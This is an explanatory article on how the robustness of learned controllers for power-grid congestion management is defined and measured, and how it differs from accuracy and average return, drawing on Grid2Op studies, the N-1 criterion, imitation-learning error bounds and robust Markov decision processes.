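# Robustness of learned controllers in critical infrastructure, and how it differs from accuracy and adversarial robustness

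## What a learned controller does in a power grid or other infrastructure

A learned controller is a program that operates physical equipment, or advises the people who operate it, using a rule learned in training rather than written by an engineer. This rule, called a learned policy, turns what the controller observes into an action. Researchers have developed such policies for power grids, traffic signals, cooling systems and chemical plants. A policy's robustness is how much of its performance it keeps when something goes wrong by accident, such as a meter failing or a storm damaging a line. Robustness differs from accuracy, which is how often or how closely outputs match known answers in test data, and from adversarial robustness, which concerns faults chosen by an opponent.

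One task for a learned controller in a grid control room is congestion management, which means keeping power lines within their thermal limits. Every high-voltage line has such a limit because current heats the conductor. If a line stays above its limit for too long, protective equipment disconnects it and its power moves to neighbouring lines. Those lines may then overload too, and a local problem can grow into a blackout. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a dispatcher prevent this, and uses it as the setting for a test of robustness and recovery.

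### One five-minute cycle

Suppose that on a windy afternoon one line out of a coastal substation carries 104 percent of its limit. The control room receives new measurements of the flow on each line, the output of each generator, and the demand at each point of consumption. Software passes these measurements to the policy, which returns a proposed remedy with its predicted effect and a confidence value. The dispatcher can accept the proposal, ask for an explanation, or look for an alternative, for instance by testing another remedy in a power-flow calculation. Then switches move or generators change their output. Five minutes later, wind and demand have shifted a little, and the cycle starts again with the grid in a new state.

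Grid operators can relieve congestion by switching. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads connect to busbars, heavy conductors that a switch can join or separate. Separating them turns one junction of the network into two, which redistributes the flows on the surrounding lines. Redispatch and curtailment are more expensive. Redispatch means paying some power stations to produce less and others more, and curtailment means cutting wind or solar output. *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025) puts Germany's congestion costs for 2024 at about 2.774 billion euros. Operating a switch costs almost nothing by comparison, but *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers still disagree about how often they can do it without wearing out the equipment.

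What makes switching hard is the number of possibilities. For a substation with two busbars, $N_{\text{lines}}$ lines, $N_g$ generators and $N_l$ loads, Marchesini and colleagues give the number of useful configurations as

$$N = 2^{N_{\text{lines}}+N_g+N_l-1} - 2^{N_g+N_l} - 1.$$

The first term is the number of ways to divide the elements between two busbars, counting mirror images once. The subtracted terms remove useless arrangements, such as a busbar that holds a load but no line. Four lines, two generators and one load give 55 configurations. On larger test grids a single substation can have more than 65,000, and a remedy may involve several substations in sequence. Dispatchers therefore rely on configurations that have worked before. The main attraction of learning here is that a policy might be able to pick a good configuration in seconds.

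### Where the policy comes from

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. A training program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. At step $t$ the grid is in a state $s_t$, the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in that state, and the action together with chance events leads to the next state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

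$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One run, from a starting state to a blackout or a planned end, is an episode.

The state is the physical condition of the grid, and the observation is the set of numbers the policy receives. The two can match in a simulator, but in a control room a meter can fail and make the observation wrong even though nothing on the grid has changed.

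The reward is a crude expression of what the operator wants. In the RL2Grid benchmark it is a weighted sum of three terms: a constant for every step the grid survives, a term that rises with spare line capacity and falls with overloads and disconnections, and a penalty for redispatch and energy losses. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, set the weights at 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 after a search. Training gives the policy no incentive to protect anything missing from the sum. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, observe that agents trained only against overloads may settle on operating points where oscillations die away too slowly, so they add a term for damping.

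*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that a controller cannot learn by trial and error on a live grid, so training usually takes place in simulation. Papadopoulos and colleagues generated 60,000 episodes of 20 steps each for a small grid of nine nodes and set 500 of them aside for evaluation. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes one exception, a policy for local distribution grids that Gao and colleagues trained in 2020 on a record of past operation, without a simulator.

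Training normally ends before deployment. After that the policy is frozen, meaning its neural network's weights stay the same however the grid behaves. The advantage is that engineers can test the same policy that will run on the grid. But a frozen policy cannot learn from poor performance in operation, so if conditions drift away from the simulated ones, engineers have to retrain it or rely on something outside the policy to correct the problem.

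### The model and the system around it

The policy is the learned model, which is one part of the control system. The system also includes meters, communication links, software that estimates the state of the grid, protective devices, the dispatcher, and a fallback, which is a simpler controller or procedure that takes over when the policy is unreliable.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) pairs a learned policy with a filter that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed its limit, the filter substitutes the admissible action that differs least from the proposal. On a 14-node test grid in normal conditions, the policy alone kept the grid running for an average of 164.3 of 200 steps, and a policy with the filter for 187.6. The second figure measures the policy and filter together, so it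 would be a mistake to credit it to the policy alone. The filter's simulation starts from the measured state, so a false reading can cause errors in both the policy and the filter.

### Surviving the loss of any one component

A dispatcher must prepare for failures as well as relieve current overloads. Grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, which the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) writes into European law. It requires that after any one component fails, the remaining ones can handle the new situation within their security limits. For example, two identical parallel lines may each be loaded to 60 percent of capacity, but if one trips, the other has to carry 120 percent. If a failure leaves the grid short of the criterion, the operator must start remedial action as soon as reasonably practicable, according to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*.

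To check a proposed switching action, then, an operator has to recalculate the flows for every single failure on the list. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, reduce the result to one number. For a grid configuration $g$ at hour $t$,

$$LF_1(g,t) = \max_b u_b(g,t),$$

where $u_b$ is the flow on line or transformer $b$ as a percentage of its thermal limit, under the worst single failure. A value below 100 means that no listed failure overloads anything in a simplified flow calculation. It does not certify voltages or dynamic stability, as they note themselves.

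### Grid2Op and its competitions

Much of the research on learned congestion management uses one simulator, Grid2Op, which the French transmission operator RTE developed. It calculates realistic power flows and imposes operating rules like those of a real grid. A line that stays overloaded disconnects, a disconnected line cannot be reconnected immediately, and generators can change their output only at a limited rate. An episode ends early if some demand goes unmet.

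RTE and its partners used this simulator to run the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions between 2019 and 2023. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the 2020 edition, which attracted more than 300 participants. Their programs had to keep a grid running through 24 test weeks of 2,016 five-minute steps each. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0, completing the week scored 80, and completing it with a further 20 percent saving in operating cost scored 100. There were two tracks, and a team from Baidu won both, with scores of 59.26 and 51.06. One track tested unfamiliar mixes of renewable energy. The other was called "robustness", although its line outages came from a programmed opponent that picked heavily loaded lines, which is closer to an attack than to an accident. The programs of all the top ten teams on each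 track simulated an action before taking it, so even here the winners did not rely on a policy alone.

Later winners relied more on combining learning with other methods. The 2022 winner combined a neural network with a search through possible sequences of actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. The 2023 winner combined a learned agent with a conventional optimiser, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

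The problem is now close to solved on the smallest grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, report an AlphaZero-style agent that survived 98.43 percent of a four-week horizon on 14 nodes, compared with 10.5 percent for doing nothing. They still conclude that reinforcement learning needs some hand-written rules. Larger grids are harder, and real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Marchesini and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, without such rules. It survived 74 percent of a month on 14 nodes but only 4 to 7 percent, roughly one or two days, on grids of 36 and 118. Adding rules from operators' practice (leave the grid alone while no line is near its limit, restore the original layout afterwards) raised survival to 99 percent on the small grid, but no algorithm they tried got beyond 29 percent on the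 larger ones. Each training run had at most 48 hours of computing, so these figures are a baseline for common methods, and learning may achieve more.

The benchmark is also less strict than the N-1 criterion in one respect, because its failures occur at random. A policy can complete an episode without encountering the outage that would have made it fail. Marchesini and colleagues recommend exhaustive checks instead, and call their benchmark only a first step towards deployment.

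### Who lets a learned policy act

Learned policies for transmission grids still run mostly in simulation. Malik wrote in 2026 that their real-world deployment "remains limited" because of strict safety requirements, brittleness under rare disturbances and poor transfer to unfamiliar grids. Papadopoulos and colleagues' agent runs in closed loop, meaning that its actions take effect without a person's approval, but on a simulated grid of nine nodes.

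Grid operators already use advisory tools, and a well-documented one involves no learning. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a system that the Dutch operator TenneT built for a part of its 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Each evening, it shows operators a choice of switching plans for the next day. It finds these plans through brute-force flow calculations and a shortest-path search, and the simpler ones often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. However, TenneT's first deployment used a fixed shortlist of plans, revised perhaps once a month, because fresh calculations took too long and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before applying it. A learned policy would remove the delay, but it would probably make it harder for operators to understand the plans in time, since it could propose an unfamiliar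 one every five minutes. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats producing recommendations that operators can audit as a separate challenge for deployment.

Day-ahead planning also leaves less room for learning than one might expect. Groeneveld and colleagues, some of them at TenneT, computed the complete set of best trade-offs for a congested Dutch day without learning, in under three minutes once the flow calculations were ready. They see promise in learned methods for fast support during the day itself. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, still consider conventional optimisation impractical for that use, and they too propose a shortlist prepared in advance. A 2022 demonstration, in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*,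 works like the dispatcher's assistant described above. A learned search proposes switching actions when the grid leaves its safe range, and a human operator evaluates them.

American operators are adopting switching too. In August 2026 the federal energy regulator approved a plan by the Southwest Power Pool to relieve congestion by switching. *FERC approves SPP ‘topology optimization’ plan for cutting grid congestion* (Howland, 2026) reports that a neighbouring operator, MISO, had saved nearly 100 million dollars that year with a similar approach. Switching plans do not require a learned policy, so these savings are not evidence for learned policies. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, was at an earlier stage with AI in October 2026, when *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) described a first meeting to exchange ideas.

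Learned control has gone further outside the power grid. Google developed a recommender for cooling its data centres, which Marot and colleagues took as a pattern for the control room. In 2018, Google announced that it had moved from recommendations to direct control under its operators' supervision. Yokogawa Electric announced that a reinforcement-learning controller had run a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022, and that ENEOS Materials, which now owns the plant, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. Both accounts come from the companies themselves. Mistakes in controlling a distillation column are also easier to contain than mistakes on a transmission grid, where the effects of one bad action can spread across a region.

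Before handing over either, an operator would want to know how well the controller does its task in the conditions it was designed and tested for. The operator would also want to know how much of that performance it keeps during an accidental disturbance, how much it keeps when an opponent chooses the disturbance to do harm, and how quickly and completely performance returns after it has dropped.

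## Accuracy and average performance, and what they leave out

People use "accuracy" to mean either a predictor's error against known answers or a policy's average return, which is the reward it collects per episode. The difference matters somewhat in practice because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, along with robustness and cybersecurity (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*).

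Consider a neural network that predicts the current on every line from the generation and demand at each node. Engineers can compute the right answers $y_i$ for $n$ test cases $x_i$ with a conventional solver, and then report the network's mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

To measure accuracy, researchers choose the test cases in advance, and the neural network's answer to one has no effect on the next. To measure average return, they run a policy in a simulator, add up its rewards in each run, and average the totals. The policy's actions help determine which states it faces, so two policies that start with the same grid conditions in the morning may face different conditions by noon. If the simulated conditions are the ones the designers expected, the average return measures nominal performance.

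Even a predictor can lack a unique right answer, because the power-flow equations sometimes have several solutions. *PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores a prediction by how far it violates the balance of power at each node, not by its distance from the one solution that a solver found.

### Scoring a controller against an expert

The simplest way to give a controller known answers is to have it copy an expert. In imitation learning, a program records the states an expert encounters and the action the expert takes in each, then trains a network to predict the action from the state. Accuracy is then the share of test states in which the network correctly predicts the expert's action.

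de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, did this on a 14-node grid. Their experts were two programs that simulate every available switching action. The "greedy" one takes the action that gives the lowest loading on the busiest line, and the other also considers the worst single line failure. The network agreed with its experts in only 76.4 percent of test decisions. Yet when it ran the intact grid by itself it completed 96.3 percent of days, against 59.8 percent for doing nothing and almost 100 percent for the experts.

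Many of the disagreements occurred where the recorded expert action was a close call. The network matched the expert action 93 percent of the time when the most similar recorded state had the same expert action, and 44 percent of the time when it had a different one. The experts' simulations also used forecasts that the network never received, so two states with identical network inputs could have different "correct" actions.

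Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, therefore replaced the single correct action with a score for each one. If action $a$ in state $s$ would leave the busiest line at a fraction $\rho_{\max}$ of its limit, its effectiveness is $e_a = 1-\rho_{\max}$, and its label is

$$\Psi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(e_a/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(e_{a'}/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.01.$$

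With two actions that leave the line at 85 and 86 percent, the labels are about 0.73 and 0.27. A third that leaves it at 95 percent gets almost nothing. On a 118-substation grid, a network trained on these labels scored 43.8 on the competition scale, where 0 is doing nothing and 80 is completing every week. The same kind of network trained on the single best action scored 38.3, and the greedy expert that supplied the data scored 37.9. A perfect copy of the expert would have done worse than the network that departed from it. (All of these agents also tried out actions in the simulator before taking them.)

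The greedy expert's weakness also shows that good decisions require more than good prediction, since a better five-minute forecast would not fix it. The expert takes the action with the best simulated result five minutes ahead, and Hassouna and colleagues argue that such an action can leave the grid in a layout that causes trouble later.

A forecast can also be more accurate on average but less accurate when a decision depends on it. Suppose a dispatcher intervenes whenever the forecast loading of a line exceeds 100 percent. Over ten hours, the true loading is 60 percent in the first nine and 104 percent in the last. Forecast A is exact for the first nine hours and gives 98 percent for the last. Forecast B is 3 percentage points too high every hour. A has the lower mean squared error, 3.6 against 9, but a dispatcher using A misses the overload, while one using B makes the right decision in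 all ten hours.

### How one mistake leads to others

When a controller splits the wrong substation, it has to work with the flows that result, and these may be unlike anything in its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an imitator $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states *that the expert visits*, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, then

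$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

The extra cost can grow with the square of the horizon $T$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) adds that this bound is tight, meaning that the cost does grow this fast on some problems.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the imitator never recovers, it incurs a loss at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Doubling the horizon therefore doubles the number of steps at which the first error can occur and about doubles the loss that follows it.

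A policy that errs independently in 0.1 percent of its decisions makes about two errors in a week of 2,016 five-minute steps, and its chance of making none is $0.999^{2016}$, or about 13 percent. If an error affects only the step in which it occurs, the policy is an excellent controller. If the first error ruins that step and every later one, the policy loses 1,150 steps on average, or about four days. The theorem's bound doesn't distinguish between these cases, because $T^2\epsilon$ is more than 4,000 steps and the week has only 2,016.

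Independent errors are a strong assumption here. The conditions that cause a policy to make errors usually last longer than five minutes, so the errors tend to cluster. If the same number of errors came in runs of ten, accuracy would be unchanged, but the chance of an error-free week would be about 82 percent.

How fast the extra cost grows depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, provided $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the *imitator* visits. If the expert could always repair a bad switching action within half an hour, or six steps, two errors a week would add a cost of about twelve steps. But if a bad action can cause a blackout, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows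 quadratically with $T$.

To get a low error rate in the states an imitator reaches, researchers can use DAgger. They let the imitator run, record what the expert would have done in each state reached, add those decisions to the training data and train again. DAgger suits power grids fairly well because the experts are programs, but those programs are slow. On a 14-node grid, the stricter expert that de Jong and colleagues used took 4.7 seconds per decision, compared with about half a millisecond for the neural network. They left DAgger for future work.

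The theorem covers policies that learn from an expert's recordings. It does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, where training exposes a policy to the consequences of its own mistakes. In imitation problems with discrete actions, such as switching, the extra cost grows at most polynomially with the horizon. Other actions, such as setting a generator's output or the opening of a cooling valve, are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The result assumes a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from recordings and does not know the system's dynamics. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states avoid the problem, and committing to several actions at a time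 also helped in the paper's simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

Results on simulated grids have been better than the worst case. The 14-node imitator chose a different action from its experts in almost a quarter of test decisions but failed on fewer than 4 percent of days. It was helped by acting only when a line exceeded 97 percent of its limit and by the grid returning to its default layout every night. Some days still ended because of a single bad action. When de Jong and colleagues simulated each proposed action first and rejected those that would worsen an overload, the share of failed days fell from 3.7 percent to about 1 percent.

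### What an average hides

Suppose a grid is in a dangerous state 0.1 percent of the time, or about two five-minute steps a week. A policy that errs in half of those states and in 0.1 percent of all others is still 99.85 percent accurate, because the states that matter most are too rare to affect its accuracy much.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025), a second study of the 14-node grid, reports a similar but less extreme pattern. A plain neural network reached 76.6 percent accuracy on the test data overall, with 94.5 percent on the default layout, which made up 46 percent of the data, and 61.3 percent on layouts where at least one substation was already split. The data also left out every day on which the expert had failed, so none of these figures covers the hardest days.

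Average return has the same problem. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, point out that doing nothing is often the best action while a grid is far from its limits, and that good decisions become crucial near an overload. A policy can therefore collect much of its reward in steps where almost any sensible policy would. They tested their own method on five unseen weeks per grid. On the largest grid it survived 435 steps on average, compared with 113 for proximal policy optimisation alone. That is a large improvement, but the same average could come from five blackouts, each after a day and a half, or from one completed week and four blackouts, each within the first three and a half hours. Five weeks is also a small sample for rare events. If a dangerous weather pattern occurs in one week out of twenty, there is a 77 percent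 chance that none of the five contains it.

A score also depends on how it combines the results of different outages. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) contrasts scores that weight every line outage equally with scores that count only the worst one. If a grid has 20 lines and can survive the loss of any except one, it scores 95 percent on the first kind and zero on the second. The N-1 criterion corresponds to the second kind. The paper proposes a compromise that counts every outage but gives the worst ones more weight.

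### Accurate models on a grid that has lost a line

In *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (2024), Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues measured how a single line outage affects power-flow predictors. They used standard test grids of 14 and 118 nodes, drew demand from a narrow range around its usual values, and split a fixed total output at random among the generators. A conventional solver computed the correct answers. The test sets held 2,000 cases with all lines in service and 2,000 with one line cut at random.

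They tested three sizes of PowerFlowNet, a graph neural network that passes information between connected nodes, and two sizes of ResNet, a more conventional network. The training data contained no outages. The mean squared errors on the 118-node grid were as follows.

| Model | All lines in service | One line out | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, small | 0.113 | 7.897 | 70-fold |
| PowerFlowNet, medium | 0.184 | 4.184 | 23-fold |
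| PowerFlowNet, large | 0.363 | 8.293 | 23-fold |
| PowerFlowNet, small | 0.415 | 7.249 | 17-fold |
| ResNet, medium | 0.594 | 4.536 | 8-fold |

Because these errors are squared, the typical error in a predicted current grew about three- to eightfold. The most accurate model on the intact grid was the second worst after an outage, and the least accurate became the second best. On the 14-node grid the errors rose 20- to 43-fold, but the most accurate model remained the most accurate after an outage.

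Dogoulis and colleagues also concluded that losing a line at a highly connected node harms predictions more than losing one at a less connected node, but the evidence is weak. They checked only one model, and on the larger grid its error rose by 13 percent when the most connected node lost a line but by 34 percent when a node of median connectivity did.

Including outages in the training data for the 14-node grid, with a probability of 10 percent per case, reduced the large PowerFlowNet's error after an outage from 1.467 to 0.078, not far above its error of 0.051 on the intact grid. Even a probability of 1 percent reduced it to 0.141. But this test probably combined new levels of demand with outages that were already in the training data. A 14-node grid has only about 20 lines, so if the training set kept its size of 10,000 cases, the 10 percent version would have included each outage about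 fifty times.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues note that PowerFlowNet's developers had neither trained nor evaluated it on outages, and outages have since become a routine part of the data. The Rivera benchmark has 859,800 solved cases on grids of 14 to 2,000 nodes, with up to two components missing, including cases at the edge of voltage collapse. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) describes training and test sets that, for a six-node grid, contain roughly equal shares of cases with zero, one or two lines out. *GENCO* (2026) still finds some common datasets too uniform for studying how models handle varied topology changes, and notes that the Rivera benchmark stops at two outages.

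An outage missing from training is a harder test. In a 2025 study, de Jong and colleagues trained imitators on the intact grid and six line outages, then tested them on two other outages. The plain network's accuracy fell from 76.6 percent on the familiar grids to 34.7 percent on the new ones. A simple graph network was less accurate on the familiar grids, at 73.0 percent, but fell only to 61.1 percent. A graph network with a richer description of each substation fell from 78.5 to 65.1 percent, and one trained on the two new outages reached 80.7 percent. Network design can therefore prevent much of the loss, but training on the right outages gives higher accuracy.

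### Whether accuracy brings robustness with it

Evidence from image classifiers suggests that more accurate models also tend to be more robust. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and tested them on data like their training data and on data that had shifted. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Across 219 models that classified photographs, a straight-line fit between the two accuracies, on rescaled axes, explained 99.6 percent of the variation. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4 percent. The pattern held for old and new types of model and for long and short training. This evidence suggests that improving accuracy is a good first step towards a robust classifier.

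Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95 percent accuracy ranged from about 50 percent accuracy, no better than chance, to 95 percent on samples from a new hospital. Some kinds of artificial noise also weakened the correlation.

The later grid studies give the rule only partial support. The best model on familiar data stayed the best on the 14-node grid, both for power-flow prediction and for imitation, but on the 118-node grid it dropped to fourth of five. One comparison involves five models and the other three, far too few to estimate a correlation. There is also reason to expect outages to affect models differently from most image shifts, because an outage changes the right answer. A dog photographed in fog is still a dog, but when a line goes out, the same generation and demand produce different flows. A model that has learned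 the intact grid very precisely may therefore have learned the wrong relationship for the grid after an outage.

Differences in accuracy between controllers may not carry over to performance. Under the two unfamiliar outages, the simple graph network was 26 points more accurate than the plain network, but its lead in days completed was only about 2 points, 86.1 percent against 83.7. De Jong and colleagues suggest that several actions often work, and that a few difficult days produce many of the unusual decisions, so many errors can spoil only a few days. With no outages, the plain network had completed slightly more days, so the ranking still reversed. A proper test would compare the returns of many policies in normal and disturbed conditions, as later experiments on multi-agent controllers do.

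## Robustness to faults, noise and changed conditions

No controller is robust to everything, so researchers need a list of disturbances before they can compare controllers. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, call a property of a system robust if it is invariant under a set of perturbations. An engineer who calls a grid controller robust therefore has to name the system (the policy alone, or the policy with its filter and dispatcher), the property (say, the share of demand supplied), how much that property may change, and the set of disturbances. The set might contain every outage of a single line, meter errors of up to 2 percent, and demand up to 10 percent above forecast. A policy that handles all of these may still fail when two lines go out at the same time.

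According to Yu, Rao and colleagues in *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks*, engineers usually identify the events in the set through risk analysis. The set therefore tends to contain events whose frequency and severity they can anticipate.

### Where a disturbance enters

A disturbance can change what the policy observes, what its actions do, how the grid responds, or which situations come up.

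Wrong observations come from noisy or broken meters and from the communication network. Zhao, Rieger and Zhu (2022) warn in *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* that delay or distortion on the fieldbus, the network that connects sensors and controllers at an industrial site, can lead to severe faults. Even a measurement that was exact when taken is wrong if it arrives after the flows have changed.

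An action goes wrong when a breaker fails to open or a generator moves more slowly than ordered. To simulate this, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mix the trained policy $\pi$ with another policy $\hat\pi$, so that the controller follows

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\pi + \epsilon\,\hat\pi .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a random $\hat\pi$, about one action in ten is random.

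The grid itself can also differ from the simulator. If a transformer has aged, the same switching action in the same state produces different power flows, so the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ have changed. Even if the equipment works exactly as modelled, a new data centre or an unusually windy winter can make states common that were rare in training.

A current reading of zero can mean that a line has tripped or that its meter has failed. If the line has tripped, its neighbours are carrying extra power and may need relief, but if only the meter has failed, the best response may be no action. A policy can often distinguish the two cases using the neighbours' readings, but only if its training included both.

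Faults can also occur together, as when a storm brings down a power line and cuts the communication cable beside it. Zhao and colleagues describe how a single hardware flaw or software bug can spread through connected components until the original fault is hard to find. Testing each kind of disturbance separately would miss such combinations.

A controller that is robust to one kind of disturbance is not necessarily robust to another. Li and colleagues tested groups of cooperating policies on traffic signals, voltage control and two robotics tasks. Policies that coped when every member's actions were disturbed could fail when one member's observations were noisy. Policies trained with MADDPG did better with disturbed actions, while those trained with MAPPO and HAPPO did better with disturbed observations. The tests included deliberate attacks as well as accidental disturbances.

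### Average, worst case and probability of staying safe

Let $J(\pi,u)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ while disturbance $u$ is present. Three common measures of robustness are

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim D}\big[J(\pi,u)\big],$$

$$R_{\min}(\pi)=\min_{u\in U}J(\pi,u),$$

$$R_{\text{safe}}(\pi)=\Pr\big(s_t\in S_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for all}\ t\le T\big).$$

$R_{\text{avg}}$ is an average weighted by the likelihood of each disturbance under a distribution $D$. $R_{\min}$ is the lowest return over the disturbance set $U$, regardless of likelihood. $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that the grid stays within its safety limits for a whole run of $T$ steps.

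Authors differ on which of these to call robustness. Li and colleagues define it by the average. *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems* (Bennis, 2025), which is about wireless networks, treats robustness as a worst-case problem over known stressors and uses "reliability" for guarantees about the probability of rare failures.

Suppose two policies face three disturbances, with these scores and likelihoods:

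| Policy | Noisy meter (0.60) | One line out (0.39) | Line out and meter failed (0.01) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 85 | 20 | 87.35 | 20 |
| Q | 88 | 86 | 75 | 87.09 | 75 |

P's average is about a quarter of a point higher. The average is the right measure for costs that add up over many events, such as a year's redispatch bill. But P's lead depends on how likely the combined fault is, which nobody knows very well. If the combined fault made up 1.5 percent of disturbances instead of 1 percent, with the other two in the same proportion to each other as before, Q would have the higher average. In a record of 200 disturbances, that change amounts to one more combined fault, three instead of two.

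The worst-case score is the one to use when a single bad result is unacceptable or when the likelihoods are guesses. Q scores 55 points higher on this measure. However, the worst-case score depends entirely on which cases are in the set. If the set included the loss of a whole substation, in which both policies score 0, their worst-case scores would be equal.

To calculate the probability of staying safe, suppose a score below 50 means some line exceeded its limit. P then stays within limits in 99 percent of disturbances, and Q in all of them. An operator can compare these probabilities with a required standard. However, at 99 percent per disturbance, P has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 independent disturbances without a violation. The measure also counts a brief overload and a regional blackout as the same failure.

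*Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) proposes criteria that combine probability with performance, such as the score a policy reaches with 99 percent probability. Here that score is 85 for P and 86 for Q, which hides the combined fault almost completely. A percentile is useful only if its threshold is strict enough to include the events that worry the operator.

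All three measures describe performance during a disturbance, so the share of normal performance that a policy retains also depends on its score in normal conditions. If policy P scores 92 in normal conditions, it retains only 22 percent of that score in the combined fault.

Worst cases are also hard to measure. Li and colleagues ran 50 simulations with randomly drawn physical conditions and reported the worst result. A sample of that size can easily miss rare dangerous conditions, so this result is an optimistic estimate of the true worst case.

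### Training on randomised conditions

The simplest way to train for robustness is to put disturbances into the simulator. In domain randomisation, the training program draws a new disturbance for each episode and adjusts the policy to raise $R_{\text{avg}}$. *Power Grid Topology Control* describes a learner that trains this way for switching. The network is given, and the program samples the variable conditions from an uncertainty set.

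Whether training favours P or Q depends on how often each disturbance occurs. With the likelihoods in the table, it would favour P, because the combined fault appears in only one episode in a hundred. If the program drew all three disturbances equally often, P would average 65 and Q 83, so training would favour Q. Designers can therefore make rare faults more common in training than they are on the real grid, but the resulting average should not be used to forecast real performance.

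### Planning for the worst plausible model

Another approach builds the worst case into the optimisation. The model of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities behind reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that its optimal solution can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, while estimates of these are often far from accurate. They and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, developed a remedy at about the same time. Instead of one estimate, the designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

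$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Taking the minimum over the set of models is like assuming that an opponent picks the worst one, but it is only a way to be cautious and applies equally to accidents.

An ordinary Markov decision process has a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version takes a minimum over the plausible probabilities $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ for each action:

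$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

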